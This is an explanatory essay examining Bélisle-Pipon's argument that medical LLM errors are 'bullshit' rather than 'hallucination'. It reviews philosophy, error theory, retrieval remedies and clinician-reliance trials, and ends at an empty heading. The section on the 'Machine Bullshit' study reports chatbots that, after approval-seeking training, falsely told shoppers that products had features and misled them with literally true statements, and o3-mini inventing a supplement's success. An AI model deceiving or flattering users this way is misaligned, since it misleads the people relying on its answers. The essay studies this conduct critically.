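# Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon on caution with large language models in medicine

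## The 2024 article and why it rejects the word "hallucination"

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon is a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University in Canada who writes about artificial intelligence in medicine. On 4 December 2024 he published an opinion article, *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine*, in the journal Frontiers in Medicine. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Bélisle-Pipon argues that LLMs make false statements because they produce text without regard for whether it is true, not because of isolated glitches, and that medicine needs safeguards before it relies on them. The article is short, has one author and reports no experiment, so its argument depends on its reasoning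 and the work it cites.

According to his staff page at Simon Fraser University (SFU), Bélisle-Pipon earned a physics degree and spent six years at Pfizer in clinical research, regulatory affairs and business intelligence before completing a doctorate in bioethics at the Université de Montréal. He joined SFU in 2021. From 2022 to 2026 he led the ethics work of two consortia in Bridge2AI, a US$130 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). His related writing includes a 2023 paper with a graduate student on mental health chatbots, a 2025 article on the tech elite's case for universal basic income, and "Fatal deception" (2026), on vulnerable users who mistake a chatbot's output for care.

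### How a chatbot gets a dose wrong

An LLM writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. Bélisle-Pipon considers this a fault in itself, because clinicians need consistency.

Nothing in this basic loop checks whether the finished sentence is true. The model produces true and false sentences by the same steps, and its sentences are often true because the text people have written on many subjects mostly agrees and is mostly right.

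Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot for the usual dose of methotrexate for an adult with rheumatoid arthritis. The chatbot recommends 15 mg once daily, in good clinical prose and with a sensible note about folic acid and blood tests. But patients take this drug once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. The only wrong word in the answer is "daily", which is far more common in prescriptions than "weekly". A leading model would probably get this question right today, but when a model does make such an error, the answer looks no different from a correct one.

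The usual name for output like this, plausible but false or unsupported, is "hallucination". Bélisle-Pipon wants medicine to call it "bullshit" instead.

### Liars, bullshitters and chatbots

"Bullshit" has been a technical term in philosophy since Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" (1986). As Robison-Greene (2025) retells it in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0*, Frankfurt starts from the idea that truth-tellers and liars both pay attention to the truth, since the liar has to track it in order to steer people away from it. The bullshitter pays it no attention. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people are what make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true.

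Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. Frankfurt thought bullshit more corrosive than lying, because the liar at least takes the truth seriously enough to avoid it.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the idea to chatbots in "ChatGPT is bullshit" in June 2024. Times Higher Education soon reported more than 400,000 reads. They object to the word "hallucination" because someone who hallucinates perceives wrongly, and an LLM doesn't perceive anything. They add that a hallucination is usually a malfunction, whereas a chatbot produces false sentences while working normally. The metaphor also suggests that connecting the chatbot to better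 sources would fix the problem, an approach they think has had little success.

They argue that the word "bullshit" fits whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to say true things, and is indifferent to truth in that sense. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that they aim at text that reads as human, and truth matters only so far as it helps with that. Either way, ChatGPT produces at least what they call soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for truth but without any intent to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit adds that intent. They argue that ChatGPT may produce this too, because it was designed to pass for a normal conversation partner, though they grant that the point depends on contested views about minds. They also accept that, on their account, the chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right,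 which many readers will find hard to accept.

### What Bélisle-Pipon adds for medicine

Bélisle-Pipon adopts the central claim of the Glasgow paper, which he quotes repeatedly, but he does not use its distinction between hard and soft bullshit. He cites Downes and colleagues, who suggest that LLMs can reach sensible answers by drawing on higher-level structure in their training, and replies that the models remain "fundamentally agnostic to empirical reality".

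His own contribution is about medicine, which has been an evidence-based practice since the 1990s. A clinician should therefore be able to say what evidence supports a dose. A bare LLM can produce the methotrexate sentence without consulting any evidence, so it falls short of that standard even if the dose is right. Bélisle-Pipon calls this fault "epistemic insouciance", a disregard for the reliability and validity of knowledge, and writes that tools that show it are unacceptable in medicine. He says the word "hallucination" "trivializes" the problem because it makes a constant property of the system sound like an occasional lapse.

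The point about evidence seems right, and it does not depend on any theory of machine minds. The point about trivialising is a claim about how a word affects the people who hear it, and he cites no test of it. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving two groups of clinicians the same chatbot, warning one group about "hallucinations" and the other about "bullshit", and counting how often each group checks the doses the chatbot gives.

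### Can software be indifferent to truth?

Fisher thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but finds a gap in the argument. Indifference seems to be a state of mind, and an LLM may not have a mind. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that by indifference they mean only the absence of an attitude, so anything mindless is automatically indifferent. Fisher doesn't contest this but objects that a bullshitter has to say something, and on the standard view, saying something requires an intention. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but nobody has spoken. If LLMs also produce words without any intention, calling them bullshitters is an "anthropomorphising category error".

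Bélisle-Pipon quotes another author on a standing complaint against "hallucination", that it likens software to a perceiving person. His replacement has a similar problem, since it likens software to a careless talker. "Epistemic insouciance" goes further, because the philosopher Quassim Cassam uses that phrase for an attitude towards truth that he considers a vice, and only an agent can have such an attitude.

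Fisher avoids the difficulty by considering how the system produces its answers instead of its mental states. Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" as answering a factual question with a statement that the system has not assessed for truth or falsity. Plain next-word generation fits this definition, but a chatbot that checks its draft against a drug database before showing it does not, even if the database is poor and the dose comes out wrong. In the same way, someone who repeats an error from a bad textbook is mistaken but isn't bullshitting.

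Fisher gives the example of asking ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, which Fisher had no reason to think ever happened. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave a cheerful account that included photographers. In November it answered that there was no record of it, although Fisher notes that other users could still get the invented story.

This definition mostly removes the personification problem, but it conflicts with Bélisle-Pipon's claim that the errors stem from the "fundamental nature" of LLMs. On Fisher's account, they stem from a default mode of operation that developers can change, so whether a given product bullshits depends on how its makers built it. Whether developers' checks work well enough for medicine is a separate, practical question.

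Gunkel and Coghlan, in "Cut the crap" (2025), want to ignore the speaker and judge only the output. Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so "wholly indifferent" misdescribes them. A human bullshitter could care about truth but doesn't, whereas whether an LLM could care about anything is highly contentious. The Glasgow account also counts every output as bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a ChatGPT list of five philosophy articles, none of which existed, with a mock referee's report from Claude that exposed real flaws in a draft paper. Few people would call the report bullshit. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. Wyatt concedes that the objections are not decisive, because a subtler account of the process might meet some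 of them.

This is tidier than the Glasgow version for sorting sentences after the fact, but it is almost useless to a doctor reading the methotrexate answer, who would already need to know the right dose to apply the label. A warning has to be based on something the reader can know beforehand, and how the system produces its text is a better candidate than the quality of the result. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could have replied from the start, in roughly the same way, that a correct answer from an unchecked process deserves no more trust when it arrives than an incorrect one.

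### An attempt to measure indifference

All of this is conceptual. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to turn it into a number. For each statement they record how probable the model takes it to be, *p*, which they estimate by putting the matter as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of the first token of the reply. They also record what the model actually claims, *y*, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index (BI) is then

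$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \sqrt{q\,(1-q)}\;\cdot\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}$$

Here *m*₁ is the average belief behind "true" claims, *m*₀ is the average behind "false" ones, *s* is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are "true". The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim. An honest model has *r* near +1 and a systematic liar has *r* near −1, but both have an index near 0 because their claims depend on their beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1, so the index preserves Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit fairly well.

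The index also distinguishes two kinds of wrong-dose error. In one, the model assigns a high probability to "daily" and writes "daily", so its output is wrong but matches its estimate. In the other, it assigns a high probability to "weekly" but still writes "daily". The Glasgow argument gives both errors the same name, though they need different fixes.

The main experiment is about shopping. A chatbot advises a customer who wants a particular feature, and its private product information shows that the cheapest item has the feature, lacks it, or leaves the matter open. Liang and colleagues ran 3,600 such scenarios on two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of training in which ratings of the answers steer the model. Here the ratings rewarded immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

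| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. Users were happier, with more than 80% of answers getting the top rating. The model's beliefs had shifted much less than its claims, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The training also made paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, more frequent and nearly doubled the damage it did to users' decisions.

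How much of this applies to hospitals is unclear. The models were small even for the time, and the reward strongly encouraged them to tell customers what they wanted to hear. In the broader test of 2,400 scenarios across 100 assistant roles, the same training raised each of four kinds of misleading language by only 8 to 10%. The published example closest to medicine is a "health consultant" promoting an immunity supplement. In that role, OpenAI's o3-mini disclosed that the product was not fully tested but added, with no support in its instructions, that the product had already helped many users.

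An appendix also reports near-maximal index scores for GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987), but these need caution because they don't match the correlations printed beside them. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini is −0.48, which by the formula would give a score of 0.52. Dividing the correlations by ten makes every row of the table consistent, so they were probably printed with a misplaced decimal point.

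The study partly supports Bélisle-Pipon's argument. It gives his term a measurable sense and shows that a chatbot can assert things its own internal estimates do not support. But he attributes the indifference to next-word prediction, while the models in this experiment tracked the facts moderately well until training for approval made them do so less closely. The indifference therefore seems to depend on the training reward rather than being a fixed property of LLMs.

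### What a clinician would do differently

A doctor who thinks of chatbot errors as hallucinations expects them to be occasional and odd, so if the methotrexate answer looks normal, the doctor may well write the prescription. A doctor who regards everything the chatbot writes as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense would look up the dose every time, even when it seems right, because fluent prose is no evidence either way. If persuaded by Fisher, the doctor would also ask whether the product checks its answers against a drug reference, and which one.

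People who use the word "hallucination" can still take the errors seriously. Kozlakidis, Wootton and Mayrhofer (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, keep the word and define it as the confident presentation of incorrect or implausible output. They worry in particular about small errors that go unnoticed. They ask for hallucination tests before deployment, counts of safety incidents per 1,000 clinical interactions, and a right for anyone involved, including patients, to trigger a review. Bélisle-Pipon's own advice, that experts should validate outputs before clinical use, follows from knowing that the errors are frequent enough to matter and hard to spot, whether or not they are called "bullshit".

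Indifference to truth does not imply that errors are frequent enough to make a system unsafe. Hicks, Humphries and Slater concede that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance, and Frankfurt's concept sets no upper limit on that accuracy. A process with no regard for truth could still get doses right more often than a tired doctor who cares a great deal about it. Showing that a system is unsafe requires an error rate for that particular system on a particular task, which Bélisle-Pipon's article does not give.

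## Whether the errors can be engineered away

Bélisle-Pipon argues that engineers cannot remove the errors. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. LLMs produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next.
2. They do not evaluate evidence or "reason in the human sense".
3. So their errors "stem from their fundamental nature", and better data or refined algorithms will not remove them.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two statements. A pocket calculator doesn't evaluate evidence either, and it hardly ever makes a mistake. The argument needs the further premise that a system can become reliable about medicine only by weighing evidence itself, and he doesn't defend that premise. "Remove" is also ambiguous. The claim may well be true if it means getting rid of every error, but no clinician meets that standard. If it means making errors much rarer, researchers can test it.

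Other writers on medicine share his view. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, state that hallucinations "cannot be fixed". Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, make the weaker claim that next-word prediction "does not inherently guarantee factual consistency". This second claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much other measures can help.

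### Is an LLM only a next-word predictor?

The objection that Bélisle-Pipon cites comes from *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024). They accept that an LLM writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), but argue that this doesn't fully explain what it does. For example, one model might learn to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Token prediction can't explain why the first is good on 1970s pitchers and poor on whisking eggs, because both models predict tokens. The explanation must include the network of associations that each model has learned. They compare explaining an LLM by token prediction alone to explaining evolution by the copying of genes alone, which misses how genes work together in a genome.

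Their other argument is about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started to reformulate it for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a water displacer because its maker has not redesigned the basic product for that use. They think LLMs are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports.

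Bélisle-Pipon replies that the models are still agnostic about reality. This partly misses the objection, because Grzankowski and colleagues set aside the question of whether LLMs grasp meaning and never claim that the models track facts. But the point about function does count against him, because his statement that LLMs are "trained to predict patterns, not to produce factual outputs" describes only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers can reward correct answers, but they can also reward the wrong thing, as Liang and colleagues did on purpose in their shopping experiment.

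A finished product may also contain more than a model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. All of them predict tokens, so knowing that a product works this way is little help in predicting how often it will be wrong.

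### Why models guess

A later account of the errors comes mostly from researchers at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the first stage of training produces some errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a judge, which accepts a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If the judge is often wrong, the model must often write false sentences:

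$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid sentences and |*E*| the number of plausible but false ones. The term *δ* measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and is usually small after this stage. A birthday question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the judge can do no better than chance, so it is wrong about half the time and the bound approaches 100%. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

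Textbooks repeat the usual doses of common drugs many times, so those facts are unlike birthdays. Facts about rare diseases and unusual drug interactions are probably closer to birthdays.

The proof supports Bélisle-Pipon's claim that the errors are not glitches, but it gives a different reason for them. It doesn't depend on next-word prediction, and Kalai and colleagues note that people also speak one word at a time. They also hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Few doctors would want such a program, but it shows that errors are unavoidable only when a system has to answer every question.

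Later training could teach models to decline more often, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then gains by answering only if

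$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model has 80% confidence in its answer, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline. Under ordinary grading, the expected score is 0.8 points, so it should answer.

Human raters add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes that preference on to the model.

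The errors therefore come partly from what developers and testers reward, which they can change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, bases 10% of its October index on accuracy on a factual test and 5% on not guessing on the same test. If a model answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. This is better than rewarding every guess, but even odds of being right are too low for prescribing.

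A model can hallucinate less by declining more questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of the subjects and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. Too much caution also makes a model less useful, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions.

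### Models that check models

One remedy that Bélisle-Pipon considers is to have a second model check the first one's output. He cites work by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers disagree in meaning. The system asks the same question several times, and a language model sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

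$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a doctor asks how long before an operation a patient should stop taking a blood thinner, and the system collects ten answers. Five mean "five days", whatever their wording, three mean "two days" and two mean "don't stop". The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give an entropy of about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An entropy like this is a warning to look the answer up. If all ten answers mean "five days", the entropy is 0, even if five days is wrong.

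So the method catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next and misses consistent ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, when the right answer is 1. With only two different answers, the entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so these ten wrong answers would look safer than the blood-thinner answers, half of which might be right.

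Bélisle-Pipon expects layering models to improve accuracy slightly while adding complexity and letting errors pass from one model to the next. He also objects that layering doesn't give LLMs "true semantic understanding". The first worry is reasonable, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The second matters less, because a check can prevent a wrong prescription without understanding pharmacology.

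Bélisle-Pipon also complains that the same question can get different answers. In *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, Roustan and Bastardot (2025) advise clinicians to test for this by regenerating answers several times. Even strong models still vary. Artificial Analysis ran 161 tasks three times each for *VIALS-AA* (2026), its test of reasoning about scientific images. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them.

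Developers can remove most of this variation by having the model always choose the likeliest next token. That makes the answers repeatable but no more accurate, and it removes the disagreement that semantic entropy measures. Clinicians may also find it harder to catch a wrong answer if the model gives it every time.

### A trusted database

Bélisle-Pipon is more hopeful about connecting an LLM to a trusted medical database. The usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, uses software to find relevant passages and add them to the question before the model answers. He warns that connecting the two carelessly could introduce new misinformation, and he wants reliable databases rather than text scraped from the web. The Glasgow philosophers he relies on were more doubtful about this approach, but the evidence since then mostly supports him.

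In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on a Chinese hospital's internal network. It reviewed 213 prescriptions twice, once without the drugs' package inserts and once with them. Senior pharmacists found hallucinations in 19.7% of the reviews without the inserts and 4.7% of those with them. With the inserts, the model flagged all 62 prescriptions that experts had judged inappropriate, along with 15 acceptable ones. The sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the study didn't test whether the model would catch them.

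In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about a German oral cancer guideline to five models, with and without access to the guideline. With access, hallucinations fell from 42% of answers to 4%. Accuracy rose mainly in the weaker models, but hallucinations fell in all five. An LLM judge produced these figures, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts. The experts were not supposed to know which answers had used the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so their ratings could not be treated as blind.

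Extra training may reduce hallucinations about as much as retrieval does. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, the average hallucination score fell from 2.3 to 1.3 with further training, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.2 with both. The differences among the three were not statistically significant. These results are direct evidence against the claim that better data can't reduce errors, but not against the claim that it can't remove all of them.

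Retrieval doesn't always help. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes one study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations about contrast agents in radiology. In another, on antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, it lowered the accuracy of two of three models. The quality of the source may also matter. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* found hallucinations in 40 of 432 answers about heart failure. The rate ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek to 14.8% for Perplexity, a product built around web search. The chatbots differ in many other ways, but the result fits Bélisle-Pipon's preference for curated databases over the open web.

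Summaries have lower error rates, partly because the model is given the facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues studied 12,999 sentences in clinical notes written by LLMs and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If hallucinations occurred independently, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, and about one in eight would contain a serious one.

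### Explanations and explicit rules

Explainable AI methods are meant to show why a system gave a particular answer. One technique displays attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model drew on each word of the question. Others work after the answer is complete, for instance by deleting parts of the question and recording how the answer changes. Bélisle-Pipon thinks these methods can trace an output back to the process that produced it but can't supply what that process lacks, because they only reveal more statistical patterns. He also calls explainability "critical" for trust in medical AI, which is consistent with this view if explanation is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

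A source is more useful for checking a dose than an account of the model's internals. Liu and colleagues built a system that shows each warning with the relevant passage from the package insert, so the pharmacist can compare the two. Moëll and Sand Aronsson suggest that the written reasoning of newer models could also serve as an explanation. But the model generates that text too, and it may not match how the model reached its answer.

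Bélisle-Pipon finds neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, the most promising remedy. A neural network could extract the drug, dose and diagnosis from a prescription, and a rule could then block daily methotrexate for arthritis every time. He grants that such systems are hard to scale and that fixed rules work poorly with ambiguous information, and he calls the systems an "incremental advance". Still, he suggests that regulators and investors might turn to them instead of putting more money into LLMs.

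Bélisle-Pipon was right that explicit rules would help, but using them did not require giving up on LLMs. Developers have instead added rules and tools to the models, and GeneGPT is an early example. The hospital system of Liu and colleagues finds package inserts by exact drug code, and if a drug has no entry, a fixed rule sends the prescription to a pharmacist. The system therefore doesn't depend on the model to detect the missing information.

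### The supposed ceiling

He based his case for moving on from LLMs partly on a 2024 Fortune column by Vivek Wadhwa, citing it for the view that they were "nearing their developmental ceiling". That prediction was wrong. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported the first score of 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

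The claim that LLMs cannot reason also fails, at least in any sense that bears on what they can do. A refined algorithm removed even the letter-counting error. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spells the word out and reliably counts one D. Bélisle-Pipon could still insist that this is not reasoning "in the human sense", but then the premise would no longer help a hospital predict how the system will behave.

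Bélisle-Pipon's caution holds up better on whether models reliably admit ignorance than on whether they can reason. MedQA can't test whether models admit ignorance, because every question has a right answer among the options. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a better test, AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open questions. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it measures what models recall without search tools. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

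By that measure, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The rate leaves out every question a model got right, so Astra was wrong on less than 59% of all questions. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, which is about 5% of all questions. Argon answered 48% correctly and guessed wrongly on about 2% of all questions. The article on Astra doesn't state its accuracy but ranks it above every model except Claude Fable 5.2. If that puts it above Carbon's 58%, Astra was wrong on at most about 25% of all questions.

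Astra is second in the firm's general ranking, well ahead of Argon. A hospital that chose between them by that ranking would get the model that is much more likely to invent an answer when its memory fails. Good retrieval would reduce the difference, since the model would rely on its memory less often.

An admission of ignorance does not make the rest of an answer safe. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist and inspected 64 replies in which the models properly declined to answer. Eleven of the 64 still contained false information about related subjects.

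## Why patients and clinicians trust the answers too much

A chatbot's error harms a patient only if somebody acts on it, so Bélisle-Pipon's case for caution also depends on how people treat its answers. He warns of "over-reliance", which means trusting or acting on a system's output more than its reliability warrants. Some reliance can be reasonable, since a junior doctor whose diagnoses are right 70% of the time may do well to defer to a tool that is right 90% of the time.

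Automation bias is a specific form of overreliance, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A pharmacist who approves a chatbot's recommendation of daily methotrexate without looking it up has relied too much on the chatbot, but it would be automation bias to approve it with a drug reference open that lists the dose as once weekly.

### Fluency, time and routine

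Bélisle-Pipon gives two reasons for overreliance in the 2024 article. LLMs write so much like people that readers accept their conclusions more easily, and most users, "especially healthcare professionals", lack the time or expertise to check everything. His June 2024 post *AI's Quiet (R)evolution in Healthcare* suggests a third reason, "AI fatigue", by which he means that people stop worrying about AI's wider effects once it becomes routine. He was writing about a profession that no longer debates the technology, so applying the term to a tired doctor checking drafts extends his idea.

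Some invented numbers show why the extension is plausible. Suppose 98 of every 100 drafts are right. A doctor who reviews 50 a day sees about one error a day. If the doctor reads carefully and catches 90% of the errors, 0.2 errors per 100 drafts reach patients. Now suppose a better model gets 99.5 of every 100 right, and the doctor, who rarely finds an error, skims and catches only 20%. Then 0.4 errors per 100 drafts reach patients, twice as many as before, even though the model makes a quarter as many errors.

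Empirical studies are needed to show whether attention falls that far and what effect fluency has. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, calls it plausible that confident prose worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Clinicians who saw wrong advice

Even a bare score, without any fluent prose, can mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested score for each. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

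*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, but for one group the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group.

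This supports Bélisle-Pipon's worry and counts against the idea that a training course is enough. But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, so part of the gap may come from losing correct advice. The trial also can't show how many physicians would have got the altered cases right on their own.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each physician's answer before and after they saw the advice. The 46 physicians answered 736 skin-disease questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

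Chanda and colleagues then separated good reliance from bad. When the physician was wrong and the tool was right, the physician switched to the tool's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the tool was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Pure automation bias would push the second figure towards zero, so these physicians were using some judgement. Their judgement depended heavily on the citations:

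| Situation | Physician thought a source supported the tool | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician wrong at first: switched to the tool's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Tool wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians' ratings also defined the columns, so a wrong answer that was persuasive for other reasons might have made its sources look better too. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that showing sources will solve the problem. A citation helps a careful reader, but it also makes a wrong answer look supported by evidence. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, and that adding visual explanations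 did not remove the harm.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

Clinicians also sometimes trust the answers too little. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it would probably have done better on these cases if they had deferred to it more. The medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* gained much more from using an LLM: 77.5% of their top diagnoses were correct with one, compared with 32.4% without.

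The most important contrary evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. A tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, reads the notes they type in the background and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or dangerous. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credits it with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

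An early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Reviewers found no sign that it had caused serious harm, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

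An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions to follow it or not unjustified. At Penda, too little reliance on the advice seems to have been a larger problem than too much.

The tool also reverses the usual division of labour, because the officer writes first and the model checks. If the officer ignores a good alert, the patient is no worse off than without the tool. A bad alert can still mislead the officer, but the officer has already formed a view. When a model writes first and a doctor checks, any error the doctor misses reaches the patient. Bélisle-Pipon's worry about checking applies mainly when the model writes first.

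Working with an LLM does not always change what doctors write. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world randomised trial, a classifier did hardly better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, though the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored it.

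### The work of checking

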